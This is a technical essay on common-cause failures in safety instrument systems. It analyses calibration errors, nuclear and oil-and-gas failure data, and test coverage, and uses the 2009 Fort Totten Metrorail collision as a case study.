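Suppose a plant has 40 pressure transmitters with a range of 50 kilopascals and allows an error of 0.5 per cent of that range. Technicians calibrate 20 of them on bench A and 20 on bench B. The reference gauge on bench B reads half a kilopascal too low at every pressure, which is 1 per cent of the range. All 40 transmitters pass, because the technicians adjust each one until it agrees with the gauge on its own bench.

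Later, an engineer checks all 40 transmitters against a third gauge. The table shows the average error for the ten transmitters in each cell. Within a cell, the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

| Transmitters | Set on bench A | Set on bench B |
|---|---|---|
| Older | +0.1% | −0.9% |
| Newer | 0.0% | −1.0% |

Together, the 40 transmitters have an average error of −0.45 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.6, and 21 are out of tolerance. An engineer who saw only these figures might decide that this model drifts badly and order replacements.

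Sorting by bench gives a different picture. Bench B set 19 of the 21 transmitters that are out of tolerance. If the bench made no difference, the chance of so uneven a split would be less than one in ten million. The averages point the same way. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 20 is

0.3 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.095

The two benches differ by 1.0 percentage points, more than ten times this amount. Older and newer transmitters differ by 0.1, which could easily be due to chance.

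The engineer could also learn something without the third gauge by swapping transmitters between the benches. Let b_A and b_B be the errors of the two reference gauges. A transmitter set on one bench takes over the error of its gauge, so a tester on the other bench sees only the difference:

apparent error = b_(bench that set it) − b_(bench that tests it)

Every transmitter shows zero error on its own bench. After the swap, those from bench B appear 1 per cent low on bench A, and those from bench A appear 1 per cent high on bench B. This shows that the benches disagree but not which one is wrong. If both gauges had been 2 per cent high because someone had set them from the same faulty master gauge, the swap would not have revealed the error.

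The error at different pressures helps identify the flaw in bench B. Transmitters set on the bench read half a kilopascal low at both zero pressure and full scale, which indicates an offset. If the scaling factor were wrong, the error would shrink as the pressure fell and disappear at zero.

The diagnosis would have been harder if the plant had bought bench B together with the newer transmitters and used it to calibrate only those. Two cells of the table would then be empty, and the remaining figures would fit a bad bench and a bad batch equally well. To tell which was at fault, the engineer would have to recalibrate some of the newer transmitters on bench A and check them against the third gauge again.

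### A part that ages and a test that misses it

In one event from NEA's study, coupling pins failed in a plant's two emergency diesel generators. The engines lost their fuel supply and could not start. The pins had weakened slowly from fatigue, which neither maintenance nor testing had caught. NEA thinks a different test could have detected the fatigue earlier, and the plant changed its tests accordingly.

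A coder could attribute the two failures to the pins or to the test. Fatigue is an internal fault of the component, so the apparent cause translates to design, but a change to the tests translates to procedures. The result then depends on the coupling factor. The coder will arrive at "predominantly design" if they think the pins' shared design linked the failures, or "predominantly procedures" if they think the shared test did.

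If the plant had fitted stronger pins and left the test alone, the corrective action would also have counted as design, and so would the root cause, whichever coupling factor the coder chose. NEA defines a root cause as the most basic reason that would prevent a recurrence if corrected, and accepts that it may vary with the defence a plant chooses. A decision made after the event can therefore change its root cause, and a tally of root causes partly reflects how plants prefer to respond.

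It is more helpful to ask why a pin broke and, separately, why both were broken at once. Fatigue answers only the question about a single pin. For the pair, suppose that staff fitted both pins on the same day, that their lifetimes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of one year, and that a monthly start test reveals any broken pin. The chance that both break between the same two tests is roughly

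P ≈ τ/(2σ√π)

where τ is the test interval. This gives about 2.4 per cent. If the pins broke purely at random after 12 years on average, the chance would be only about 0.35 per cent. Pins of the same age tend to fail at about the same time, even when the test finds every pin that has already broken. (The lifetimes are only an illustration.)

Each explanation leads to a different remedy, and also to a different search for similar faults.

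| Diagnosis | What the plant changes | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| The pin is too weak | It fits a stronger one | Machines with the same pin |
| The test misses fatigue | Staff inspect the pins for wear | Other parts that the same test leaves out |
| The pins are the same age | Staff replace them at different times | Other redundant parts renewed together |

In the example, fitting the two pins five years apart would cut the chance of a double failure to about one in 20,000. Inspecting for fatigue would be even better if it let staff replace each pin before it broke. A stronger pin would also solve the immediate problem, but the next part to age could surprise staff in the same way. For this event, it is therefore more useful to blame the test than the pins, although the pins did wear out.

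Coders sometimes take the same view. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, that corroded and stuck open because the plant had left them out of its periodic tests. Corrosion is a standard example of an internal fault, but the event is in the 2025 study, so its coded cause must have been human action, maintenance or procedure.

Wishart and colleagues go further, arguing that because nuclear plants do not normally run equipment until it breaks, a failure from age or wear probably results from a design or installation error, or from inadequate testing and maintenance. This is persuasive for a pin that weakens over years, but less so for an electronic part that works perfectly one day and fails the next, because no inspection would have given a warning. If every failure counted as a failure of maintenance, the category would no longer help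 anyone decide what to change. A reasonable compromise is to attribute the failure to the test when the part was detectably declining for longer than the interval between tests.

### Should the calculation include systematic faults?

IEC 61508 leaves systematic failures out of the calculated probability because engineers cannot easily predict the events that lead to them, whereas they can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy. To control systematic failures, the standard relies on the quality of the work, including hazard analysis, design reviews, verification and testing.

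Schäbe says that these measures exist so that engineers can treat systematic failures as negligible compared with random ones. Expert groups compiled the measures from experience, and Schäbe adds that nobody knows how to describe systematic failures with probabilities. Some systematic failures don't fit any statistical model. For example, equipment that cannot withstand the high voltage of a railway's power supply will fail at once, however well it performed in the laboratory.

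In the *Functional Safety Podcast* from the consultancy Kenexis, the speaker calls it "a fool's errand" to apply the usual formulas to systematic failures, because these failures are part of the system and occur every time. The calculation will therefore be inaccurate and lead to bad decisions.

The PDS method includes systematic failures so that its result predicts how the equipment will perform in the field. Hauge separates systematic failures that a test can detect, such as a detector left in bypass after the previous test, from those that appear only on a real demand, such as a software error introduced during an update. P_TIF covers the second group. Lundteigen notes that the PDS result may therefore differ from the IEC 61508 figure for the same equipment.

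Hauge and colleagues warn that uncritical analyses can produce extremely good but unrealistic figures, which undermines confidence in reliability analysis. They recommend their own result for comparing designs and following trends in operation, but do not regard it as the true value.

In the calibration example from Swain and Guttmann's handbook, a technician sets up the test equipment wrongly one time in 100 and then adjusts the first channel to match. The table shows the effect of adding this error to the earlier PFD of 5.3×10⁻⁴ for a pair of channels, on the assumption that two wrong settings disable the pair until the next calibration.

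| Chance of adjusting the second channel without suspicion | Both channels wrong | PFD of the pair | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error left out of the calculation | – | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 1% | 1×10⁻⁴ | 6.3×10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 10% (handbook's estimate) | 1×10⁻³ | 1.5×10⁻³ | 2 |
| 100% | 1×10⁻² | 1.1×10⁻² | 1 |

Leaving the error out means assuming that it never happens, which makes the figure too low. But including it gives a result anywhere from level 3 to level 1, depending on a guess about one person's alertness. A plant could then appear to improve its safety by choosing a more optimistic guess.

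An analyst can assign a probability to a systematic failure even though it recurs every time staff use the faulty procedure. A wrong calibration sheet affects every channel that staff set from it, but an analyst who has not found the error does not know whether a given sheet is wrong. The probability expresses that uncertainty as how often such sheets are wrong, so the analyst has to estimate it from experience with many procedures. Slips such as a forgotten bypass are easier to count because each test is a new opportunity to make one.

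Calculations meant to exclude systematic failures often include some of them. The American cause codes behind the usual common-cause estimates include inadequate procedures and inadequate maintenance. An analyst who takes β, the share of failures that strike both channels, from such data has already counted some systematic failures, so adding a separate term for calibration errors may count those errors twice. The Nuclear Energy Agency sees the same risk in combining common-cause data with human reliability analysis, but still recommends using both. Human reliability analysis examines in detail how people might fail in carrying out a procedure, but does not easily identify a procedure that is itself inadequate.

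Analysts could avoid much of the dispute by reporting the hardware figure and the estimate for procedures separately. A designer could then compare two circuits by their hardware figures. An operator who wants to know how often the system will fail could add the estimate for procedures to the hardware figure and see how much of the total depends on judgement.

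## How often test procedures lie behind common-cause failures

About one in eight events in the international database of common-cause failures at nuclear plants has an inadequate procedure as its apparent cause. The database is the largest source of evidence for analysts who add an estimate for procedures to a hardware figure. The share can be calculated from two Nuclear Energy Agency studies that each compare a selected group of events with the whole database. In its study of testing, the agency attributes 39 per cent of the selected events to inadequate procedures, three times the usual share, which must therefore be about 13 per cent. In its 2025 study of human failures before accidents, the proportion is 47 per cent, or 3.6 times the usual share, which also implies about 13 per cent.

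The share for test procedures alone could be higher or lower than 13 per cent. That figure includes procedures for maintenance and operation, but it leaves out many events in which a poor test failed to reveal a design error, because coders may record the design error as the cause.

### Events that ordinary tests missed

For the study of testing, NEA's analysts searched about 1,800 events for faults that the normal tests could not detect, either because the tests were too narrow or because no suitable test existed. They looked for faults that had lasted longer than the test interval and were found by other means, such as an unscheduled or laboratory test. They also looked for events apparently caused by an inadequate procedure, where the plant responded by changing its procedures or test policies. In addition, they searched descriptions and comments for the word "test" and took suggestions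 from member countries.

This produced 71 events. The analysts then removed five in which they judged the testing adequate and seven they classed as errors in commissioning the plant. The remaining 59 had the following root causes.

| Sole or main root cause | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 34 | 58% |
| Design | 18 | 31% |
| Human action | 5 | 8% |
| None predominant | 2 | 3% |

The 58 per cent covers only events that the analysts chose because testing was suspect, so it is not the share of procedures among all common-cause failures. One of the selection rules also raises the figure, because it automatically makes procedures the main root cause of any event with an inadequate procedure as its cause and a change of procedure as its remedy. Only 23 events had an inadequate procedure as their apparent cause, so the rule can have applied to at most 23. Without those 23, procedures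 would still be the main root cause of 11 of the other 36 events, or 31 per cent.

In eight of the 59 events, or 14 per cent, every component in the group had failed completely, compared with about 9 per cent in the whole database. The sample is too small to conclude much from this difference, since a random sample of 59 events from the database would contain at least eight complete failures about 15 per cent of the time.

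Three of the eight complete failures involved level measurement: the outdated calibration procedure, the miscalculated calibration signal and the wrong power supply described earlier. That is a large share of the complete level measurement failures on record, since *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, by Brück, Johanson and colleagues, lists only seven in the database as of November 2017. But only five of the 59 events involved level measurement. Most of the others involved diesel generators, pumps and valves, so the study is mainly about the machinery that safety instruments control.

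Staff found 20 of the faults outside planned tests, for example through an unscheduled test, a simulator test or news of a similar event at another unit. Only three were found during a real demand. Nineteen events affected more than one unit. In about a third of the events, NEA could not identify any defence that had kept the fault from disabling the whole group. Some plants may have been lucky, although NEA notes that the event descriptions may have been too short to show what helped.

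### What was wrong with the tests

NEA sorted the weaknesses in testing into four categories.

| Category | Events | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the test | 16 | The test left out operating modes (3 events), operating conditions (2) or aspects of the system (11) |
| Quality assurance | 33 | Nobody made sure that the procedure was complete, adequate, valid and up to date |
| Performance of the test | 9 | Staff had poor instructions, equipment or training, or skipped a step |
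| Verification of operability | 18 | Nobody confirmed that the equipment would work after a test, maintenance or a modification |

The table covers 57 events and leaves out two whose weakness NEA could not identify. The numbers add up to 76 because many events are counted more than once. Brück and colleagues explain that a step missing from a test procedure could count as too narrow a scope, as incomplete quality assurance or as a failure to verify operability after the test.

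Quality assurance is the largest category partly because almost any flaw in a written procedure is also one that a reviewer should have caught. The small number for performance is more informative because it suggests that careful work by the testing crew would have prevented only a minority of these events.

One event in NEA's list may be an exception to its finding that none of the events came from too long a test interval. An adhesive coating kept a pilot valve from opening, and according to the event's entry, the one-year test interval was too long to detect the problem in time. But NEA placed the event under the extent of the test.

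Some of the seven commissioning errors would also have fitted the study. NEA left them out on the grounds that regular testing had caught the problems before they became complete failures. At one plant, however, both level sensors in the containment sump were in the wrong position for more than 16 years without anyone noticing, because the periodic test only simulated draining. At another, builders had mixed up three of the four gauge lines on the accumulators, tanks that hold water for emergency cooling. Normal tests did not reveal this because staff did not empty the tanks. Including these two events would have raised the number for level measurement from five to seven.

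### Procedures and people in the worst failures

Human and procedural errors are much more common among the most severe events than among the mild ones. The table shows how many events of each severity met the selection rule described earlier for the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2025 study. That rule excludes events caused by hardware or the environment.

| Severity | All events | Events from people or procedures | Share |
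|---|---|---|---|
| All components failed | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| At least two failed, but not all | 227 | 53 | 23% |
| At least one failed, others impaired | 468 | 103 | 22% |
| All impaired, none failed | 471 | 120 | 25% |
| Several impaired, at least one sound | 406 | 57 | 14% |
| Total | 1,709 | 397 | 23% |

If severity were unrelated to cause, the chance of so large an excess among complete failures would be less than one in a billion. Chatri and colleagues point to the procedures and staff that redundant components share.

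The contrast is even greater for level instruments. People or procedures caused 17 of the 24 events in which every instrument was impaired but none had failed completely, but only four of the 82 in which at least one instrument was unimpaired. A shared calibration error would produce this pattern, because it shifts all the readings without stopping any of the instruments.

NEA's *Summary of Phase VIII of the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project* reports that almost 60 per cent of complete failures involve human failure, rather than 47 per cent. The figure is probably higher because the definition is looser. It covers insufficient maintenance, inadequate procedures and mistakes by staff and contractors, and does not require a particular code for the link between the components.

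The Nuclear Energy Agency examined 51 complete failures in detail. It dropped several of the original 64 because they came from countries that had left the project, and added a few others. Procedures were the sole or main root cause in 39 of the 51, or 76 per cent. This figure is even less representative than the 58 per cent in the study of testing, because the agency selected only events that involved procedures or human actions, and excluded those with design as the root cause. It shows only that procedures were a more common root cause than human actions among the selected events.

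In the same study, staff introduced the fault during surveillance testing in 14 events and during maintenance in 22. Fourteen is about a tenth of the 137 complete failures in the database. This is only a rough estimate of how often testing itself leads to the loss of a whole group, because the 51 events do not match the original selection exactly. It also leaves out complete failures from design errors that a test failed to reveal.

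Eight of the 51 failures were discovered during a real demand, compared with three of the 59 in the study of testing. All eight had gone unnoticed for a long time. Operators noticed another 13 through monitoring in the control room, so even a complete failure can be easy to notice if it affects something displayed there.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) covers common-cause failures from 1980 to 1995. Human errors related to procedural problems caused only a small percentage of them, but those failures usually had greater effects than the others. In one example, staff drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency diesels at once for a chemistry check.

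This "small percentage" is not directly comparable with the 13 per cent in the international database. The NRC separately lists maintenance practices, which include the quality of maintenance procedures, as a major contributor. The American collection covers pumps, valves, diesels, batteries and similar equipment, but no level or pressure transmitters.

### Events at several units

Design is more prominent than shared procedures in common-cause failures that affect several reactor units. NEA's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* covers 87 events and identifies design as the root cause of nearly 60 per cent. An identical design linked the units in 27 events, while organisational factors, mainly test and maintenance procedures, linked them in 17.

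One reason may be that more units share a design than share a procedure. In a survey of 74 nuclear sites, the NEA found that units at some sites use the same test and maintenance procedures, while those at others share them only partly or not at all. An operator that runs a whole fleet from one central procedure loses the protection of differing procedures, so the figures for nuclear plants could understate its risk.

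Sixteen of the 87 events affected several sites, including three of the four level-measurement events. The numbers are tiny, but they give no reason to think that instrument faults stay within one site.

### Data from oil and gas

The clearest evidence from outside nuclear power concerns common-cause failures in general. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They discussed the failures with operating staff and decided which had a common cause. They then used the results to propose new values of β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause.

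| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common-cause events | New β | Earlier β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |

For every group, the new value is at least twice the old one. The old values were based largely on expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier calculations for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. The *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the factors in the 2013 edition.

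The change matters for the pair of level channels used as an example earlier. With β = 5%, its probability of failure on demand was 5.3×10⁻⁴. With β = 15%, it becomes

0.15 × 0.0175/2 + (0.85 × 0.0175)²/3 ≈ 1.4×10⁻³

This lowers the pair from safety integrity level 3 to level 2 before the analyst has added any allowance for faults the test cannot reveal.

The new values are averages over very different installations. Some had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment, while others had an excessive share. A single event can also affect many components, so the raw counts can be misleading. Common-cause events account for 29 per cent of the transmitter failures in the table, but the proposed β is about half that.

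These factors cover every shared cause, so they cannot show whether test procedures matter as much in oil and gas as in nuclear power. Hauge and colleagues do recognise procedures as a possible cause. Their checklists for adjusting β to a particular installation include procedures and training under operation and maintenance, one of three main headings alongside design and environment. Buncefield and Texas City show that poor testing can disable safety equipment outside nuclear plants, but two accidents are too few to estimate how often this happens.

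### Faults missing from the records

A database can contain only the faults that somebody has found. This affects hidden faults much more than ordinary ones, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that faults arise at a constant rate over an observation period of T years, and that each takes L years on average to find, with the same chance of discovery every year. The share that staff have found by the end of the period is

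share found = 1 − (L/T)(1 − e^(−T/L))

Over 20 years, staff would find about 97 per cent of faults that take half a year to find on average, but only 45 per cent of those that take 15 years. If the slower faults make up 10 per cent of recorded events, their true share is almost 20 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but delays of 13 to 24 years occur in NEA's study. The calculation also rests on the assumption that someone will eventually find every fault. If a plant closes before any demand or special check exposes a wrong setting, that fault is never recorded.

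Minor events may be missing because, as Chatri and colleagues point out, plants may have to report a small impairment in one country but not in another. People and procedures cause a smaller share of minor events than of severe ones, so leaving out minor events would make procedures look more important overall than they are. Hidden faults cause an error in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which error is larger.

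Chatri and colleagues expect the data to be complete and accurate because each country has to submit a formal statement of completeness. However, NEA's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failures of Batteries* warns that its data, 85 events from 1980 to 2019, do not necessarily cover the full period for every country.

The database is better at showing how often equipment fails. According to Chatri and colleagues, its 2,197 events come from about 209,000 group-years, where a group-year is one group of similar components observed for a year. That is about one event per 100 group-years. There are 173 complete failures, or about one per 1,200 group-years.

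Level measurement had ten complete failures in 11,620 group-years, a rate of 8.6×10⁻⁴ a year. The pair in the earlier example had almost the same rate of shared failures, βλ = 8.8×10⁻⁴ a year with β = 5%. The agreement is partly luck, because many real groups have more than two instruments, but it suggests that the example was realistic for failures that people eventually notice.

The record for digital instrumentation is far too short for such a calculation. It contains ten events, five of them complete failures, from only 59 group-years of observation. For now, the project's members intend to concentrate on qualitative lessons from these events.

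No similar calculation is possible for procedures, because the database counts groups of components. To estimate the chance that a calibration procedure is wrong, an analyst would need to know how many procedures are in use and how many have been found to be faulty. The 0.5 per cent chance of a shared hidden fault in the earlier examples therefore remains an assumption. A plant could replace it with a measured value by checking a random sample of its procedures against an independent reference and counting the errors.

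## Checks that expose a hidden fault

Several checks can reveal faults that the routine test misses. Each check also misses some faults, and most cost more than the routine test.

### Comparing channels with each other

Operators compare redundant channels constantly, because it costs almost nothing. Suppose that the true value is x, that all channels share an error c, and that channel i also has a small error eᵢ of its own. It then shows

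reading of channel i = x + c + eᵢ

and two channels differ by

(x + c + e₁) − (x + c + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

Taking the difference between two channels' readings cancels any error they share. The comparison can therefore reveal a channel that has drifted alone, but not a wrong calibration value that both channels received, however large the error. Adding a third channel and averaging the readings reduces the effect of the channels' separate errors but does not reduce an error common to all three.

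An independent reference with its own error r shows x + r, without the shared error c, so channel 1 differs from it by c + e₁ − r. The shared error becomes visible once it is clearly larger than e₁ and r. In their study of oil and gas installations, Hauge and colleagues describe two pressure transmitters that both gave lower values in the control room than the manometers (simple pressure gauges). Staff noticed this by chance and never found the cause. Since both transmitters were wrong in the same direction, comparing them only with each other might not have revealed the fault.

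The reference has to be independent of the fault it is meant to expose. A second gauge with its own calibration history will expose a scaling error in the first, unless someone set both gauges from the same faulty master. It will not expose a wrong target value, such as one calculated with the wrong density. To find that error, the plant needs an instrument that works differently, such as a radar gauge that measures the distance to the surface. In the same Norwegian study, nine level transmitters gave wrong readings because their measuring principle did not suit the application. Another transmitter of that type would probably have had the same error.

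A second instrument costs money to buy, calibrate and maintain. When its readings differ from those of the first, staff also have to find out which instrument is wrong.

### End-to-end tests

An end-to-end test applies the real physical condition at the sensor and observes the final protective action. It can reveal a gap between partial tests, a sensor in the wrong position or a wrong setting, as long as the tester bases the expected result on the hazard and not on the calibration sheet. For example, if the alarm should sound when the water is 1 metre deep, the tester has to measure the depth of the water.

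Redundancy can still mask a fault in such a test, as it could have in the blowout preventer's deadman system. To expose such a fault there, a tester would have had to run the sequence on each computer separately as well as on all of them together. HSE lists failures associated with redundant channels and diagnostic functions among those an insufficient test may miss. The test also covers only the conditions under which it is run. Draining a cold tank on ordinary power does not show how the instruments behave when the water is hot or the grid has failed.

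Realistic tests are expensive and sometimes impossible. In its 1992 evaluation, the NRC noted that much of the testing under design-basis conditions, the accident conditions that a design assumes, cannot be done on installed equipment. Testing prototypes instead is costly and not always practical. Simulators can partly make up for this. NEA describes a simulator test in which staff discovered that pumps might have tripped needlessly because their electrical protection lacked an interlock. A plant can also take readings when the process passes through the relevant state anyway, for example when staff drain a tank for maintenance.

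### Different crews and staggered tests

A second crew can catch a slip or a misunderstanding by the first, but will repeat an error in the written procedure. In the handbook's calibration example, one technician who sets both channels has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting both wrong. Two crews with separate equipment each have a 1 per cent chance of a wrong setup, so the chance that both channels are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent.

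When a separate crew handles each channel, each crew sees only one surprising adjustment and has less reason to be suspicious. The chance that exactly one channel is wrong is therefore about 2 per cent, whereas a single technician would usually have found the mistake and corrected both. This is a good trade for a one-out-of-two pair, because one working channel is enough and the two displays will disagree. However, the plant has to pay for more trained staff and equipment.

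One plant changed the logic for isolating the containment, the building around the reactor, but missed one group of valves. During shutdown, the isolation would not have been available as the technical specifications required. After this event, NEA recommended varied maintenance teams, which it thinks would have been more likely to notice the missed valves. It also thinks the plant should have tested the change during shutdown.

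Staggering means testing the channels at different times, say one in January and the other in July. If staff check the second channel whenever they find the first one failed, a shared failure lasts a quarter of a year on average instead of half a year. For the pair used as an example earlier, with yearly tests of each channel and β = 5%, the probability of failure on demand becomes

PFD ≈ βλτ/4 + (5/24)((1 − β)λτ)² ≈ 2.8×10⁻⁴

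instead of 5.3×10⁻⁴. The number of tests is the same.

Staggering also makes the comparison between channels more useful. If a gauge goes wrong in January, only one channel has the bad setting until July, so the displays disagree for six months. Staggering does not expose a calibration sheet that was wrong from the start, because both channels already have the error. A plant also cannot easily stagger tests that require a shutdown.

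In one event, staff modified check valves in two redundant trains, and faults with the locking devices kept the valves from staying closed. According to NEA, a backflow test on the first train would have prevented the failure of the second.

### Retesting after a modification

A full retest can reveal faults that a repair or modification has introduced. At one plant in NEA's study, staff replaced the timing relays of some circuit breakers with another manufacturer's model and did not realise that the wiring had to change too. The breakers would have failed to switch in one scenario for restoring auxiliary power. Checking that each new relay worked would not have revealed this. NEA recommends testing the complete system after such changes. At another plant, two emergency diesels ran too slowly. Staff had skipped a test after replacing the first engine's speed governor, and someone had adjusted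 the second engine's governor incorrectly.

Repeating an inadequate test does not help. Staff tested the two replaced level transmitters, but only with a simulated draining. A full retest also takes time at the end of a job, when everyone wants the equipment back in service.

### Inserting a fault on purpose

An engineer can find out whether a test detects a certain fault by creating that fault and running the test. For example, an engineer can set a spare transmitter wrongly and ask a colleague to check it by the normal procedure. If the transmitter passes, the procedure is inadequate for detecting that fault. The Lion Air investigators fitted a sensor with a known error to an aircraft and found that the installation test revealed the error.

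Estimating test coverage in this way takes many faults. If a test catches all of n inserted faults, the share it misses is, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test detects all of 20 inserted faults, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the proportion of faults it misses is 14 per cent. With 59 faults, the limit is 5 per cent. An engineer who wants to support a claim of 95 per cent coverage therefore needs the test to detect 59 different faults without a miss, and those faults must be representative of the ones that really occur. Engineers can insert only faults that someone has thought of. Someone may also forget to remove an inserted fault, so it is safer to use a spare component or to finish with a normal test known to detect the fault.

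### Checking the procedure against the drawings

Comparing a test procedure with the circuit drawings can reveal an untested wire, a parallel path that staff never trigger alone, or a step that wrongly locks out both diesels. It doesn't wear the equipment or take it out of service. It cannot reveal an error in the drawing, such as the upside-down switches on Genesis, or equipment that differs from the drawing, such as the reversed coil on the Deepwater Horizon.

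The work is slow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated 2,000 hours per response for logic circuits alone. In 1992 it had estimated that systematically examining a plant's important common-cause failures would cost about $200,000, or one person's work for a year.

### What two tests miss together

Since each check has a blind spot, plants need to combine them. Suppose test A misses 5 per cent of fault types and test B misses 10 per cent. Multiplying the two gives the share that escapes both, 0.5 per cent, only if the blind spots are independent. The table shows other possibilities. The last column assumes that all fault types are equally likely and that the equipment had a 1 per cent chance of a fault before the tests.

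| Share of A's missed faults that B also misses | Missed by both tests | Chance of a fault after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% (independent) | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Half | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| All | 5% | 0.05% |

In the last row, B adds nothing because it finds only faults that A also finds. Two tests that use the same calibration sheet are close to this case when the fault is an error in the sheet.

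The best second test may therefore have lower coverage than the alternatives. At Buncefield, looking at the lever after the test would have revealed very few of the switch's possible faults, but it would have revealed the fault that the test could not.

Engineers can estimate how often two tests miss the same faults by running both on the same set of inserted faults. Out of 200 faults, test A should miss about 10 and test B about 20. If the misses are independent, both tests should miss about one of the same faults. If both miss the same eight, the second test adds much less than its coverage suggests.

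### The Fort Totten collision

Shortly before 5 p.m. on 22 June 2009, a Metrorail train in Washington, D.C., hit the back of a train that had stopped near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital. An automatic control system should have kept the trains apart, but it was no longer detecting the stationary one. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reports the official investigation.

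Metrorail divides its track into sections, each with a track circuit. A transmitter sends a coded audio signal into the rails at one end, and a receiver picks it up at the other. As long as the signal arrives, it holds up a relay, indicating that the section is empty. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and the section counts as occupied. A broken wire or a dead transmitter also makes the relay drop, so these faults stop trains needlessly and do not cause collisions.

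At Fort Totten, the receiver picked up a signal that had not come through the rails. Transistors in the transmitter produced bursts of unwanted oscillation in step with the coded signal. The bursts travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, which treated them as genuine. If R is the signal through the rails and S the stray signal, the relay stays up when

R + S > threshold

A train reduces R almost to zero but does not block the path through the rack. If S alone exceeds the threshold, the system cannot detect the train.

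Five days before the accident, a crew replaced the device that connected the transmitter to the rails. To make the relay respond, they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent, which was within the normal range. In later tests, the stray signal prevented detection at 55 per cent but not at 30 or 60. From the day of the replacement, the circuit missed almost every train. The trains lost their speed commands in the section, but their momentum carried them into the next one, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, a train stopped inside the 225-metre section, and the system kept sending speed commands to the train behind it.

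#### Where to place the shunt

To test a track circuit, a technician lays a shunt, a conductor with about the same resistance as a train's axle, across the rails and checks that the relay drops. The standard procedure required this test at only one position, 3 metres inside the transmitter end. The table, which includes an earlier failure near Rosslyn station, shows why one position was not enough.

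| Position of the shunt | Rosslyn circuit, 2005 | Fort Totten circuit, after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter end | Detected | Detected |
| Middle | Not detected | Not detected |
| Receiver end | Detected | Detected intermittently |

The shunt's position may matter because a shunt close to the transmitter changes the load on it, and the oscillation occurred only when the signal in the transistors reached a certain strength.

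Soon after the replacement, a second crew carried out the quarterly test with a shunt at the transmitter end, and the circuit passed. The circuit had also been flickering between "occupied" and "empty" with no train present, but the technicians made no adjustment because they took the pass to mean it was safe. The leader of the installation crew said she had used three shunts and the circuit had detected them all. The NTSB doubts that any of them was in the middle, where the circuit consistently failed the investigators' tests.

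#### A better test that few people knew about

In the near-collisions at Rosslyn on 7 June 2005, a track circuit failed to detect a stopped train, and the operator of the next train braked about 15 metres short of it. The second train then moved into the same section and also went undetected, and a third stopped about 6 metres behind it. Engineers found that the circuit could detect a shunt at either end but not in the middle. They replaced all its components without finding a definite cause. When investigators tested the old modules in 2009, they found the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten, and records showed that the circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

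Twelve days after the 2005 near-collisions, the transit authority issued a bulletin requiring a shunt in the middle of the circuit as well as at the transmitter end. After the 2009 collision, NTSB interviewed five technicians and a supervisor. All six had worked there in 2005, but none knew of the requirement. The test form had boxes for the two ends of the circuit but none for the middle, and a new procedure with three shunt positions was still a draft.

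NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the transit authority, lists two probable causes: the failure of the track circuit's electronic modules, and the authority's failure to adopt the better test as standard across the system. Either crew could have discovered the fault before the accident if the shunts had been in the right places.

The authority also had software, developed after Rosslyn, that searched past data for disappearing trains. It flagged any section that became "empty" less than three seconds after the next became "occupied", because even a short train cannot leave a section that quickly. This comparison between circuits works because the movement of a real train provides an independent reference. But it finds a fault only after the system has failed to detect a train. The engineers had recommended running the software once a month, but the authority had no records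 showing that anyone did. A monthly check would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days before the collision. After the collision, staff ran it twice a day.

In late 2009, technicians examined 1,482 track circuits with an oscilloscope, which shows the shape of the signal. They found stray pulses reaching the receiver in 82 circuits, and in eight of these the pulses were strong enough to require correction under the authority's limit. A shunt placed in the middle of a circuit shows whether the circuit fails to detect a train now, while an oscilloscope can also find circuits that might fail after the next power adjustment. The NTSB still considered the remaining risk unacceptable and recommended removing all modules of that generation.

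### Building the checks into routine tests

The engineers who investigated Rosslyn had found the right test, but it did not become part of routine work. Lundteigen and Rausand's method, published in 2007 for oil and gas installations, addresses this kind of gap. Lundteigen explains in *Safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2009) that common-cause failures get much attention during design but little follow-up during operation. The method therefore adds checks to the function tests plants already carry out, and gives staff checklists and analysis tools to prevent common-cause failures, reveal them and find their root causes.

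The method also offers guidance on interpreting common-cause failures in equipment that staff test only periodically. These failures are hard to interpret because two channels may fail months apart but be discovered in the same test. A cause that staff did not remove after the first failure may also disable another channel after the next test, so that the two failures look unrelated.

Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues applied a similar approach to maintenance records. For each systematic failure, they asked whether the same cause could have disabled other components within a short time. One flow transmitter, for example, was still in test mode after its previous test, which is a reason to check every transmitter that the same crew tested. The researchers recommend giving common-cause failures their own code in the records and finding the root cause before a component returns to service. Some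 staff had instead operated slow shutdown valves repeatedly until they closed fast enough, then put them back into use. At one installation, special training in calibrating gas detectors seems to have reduced errors.

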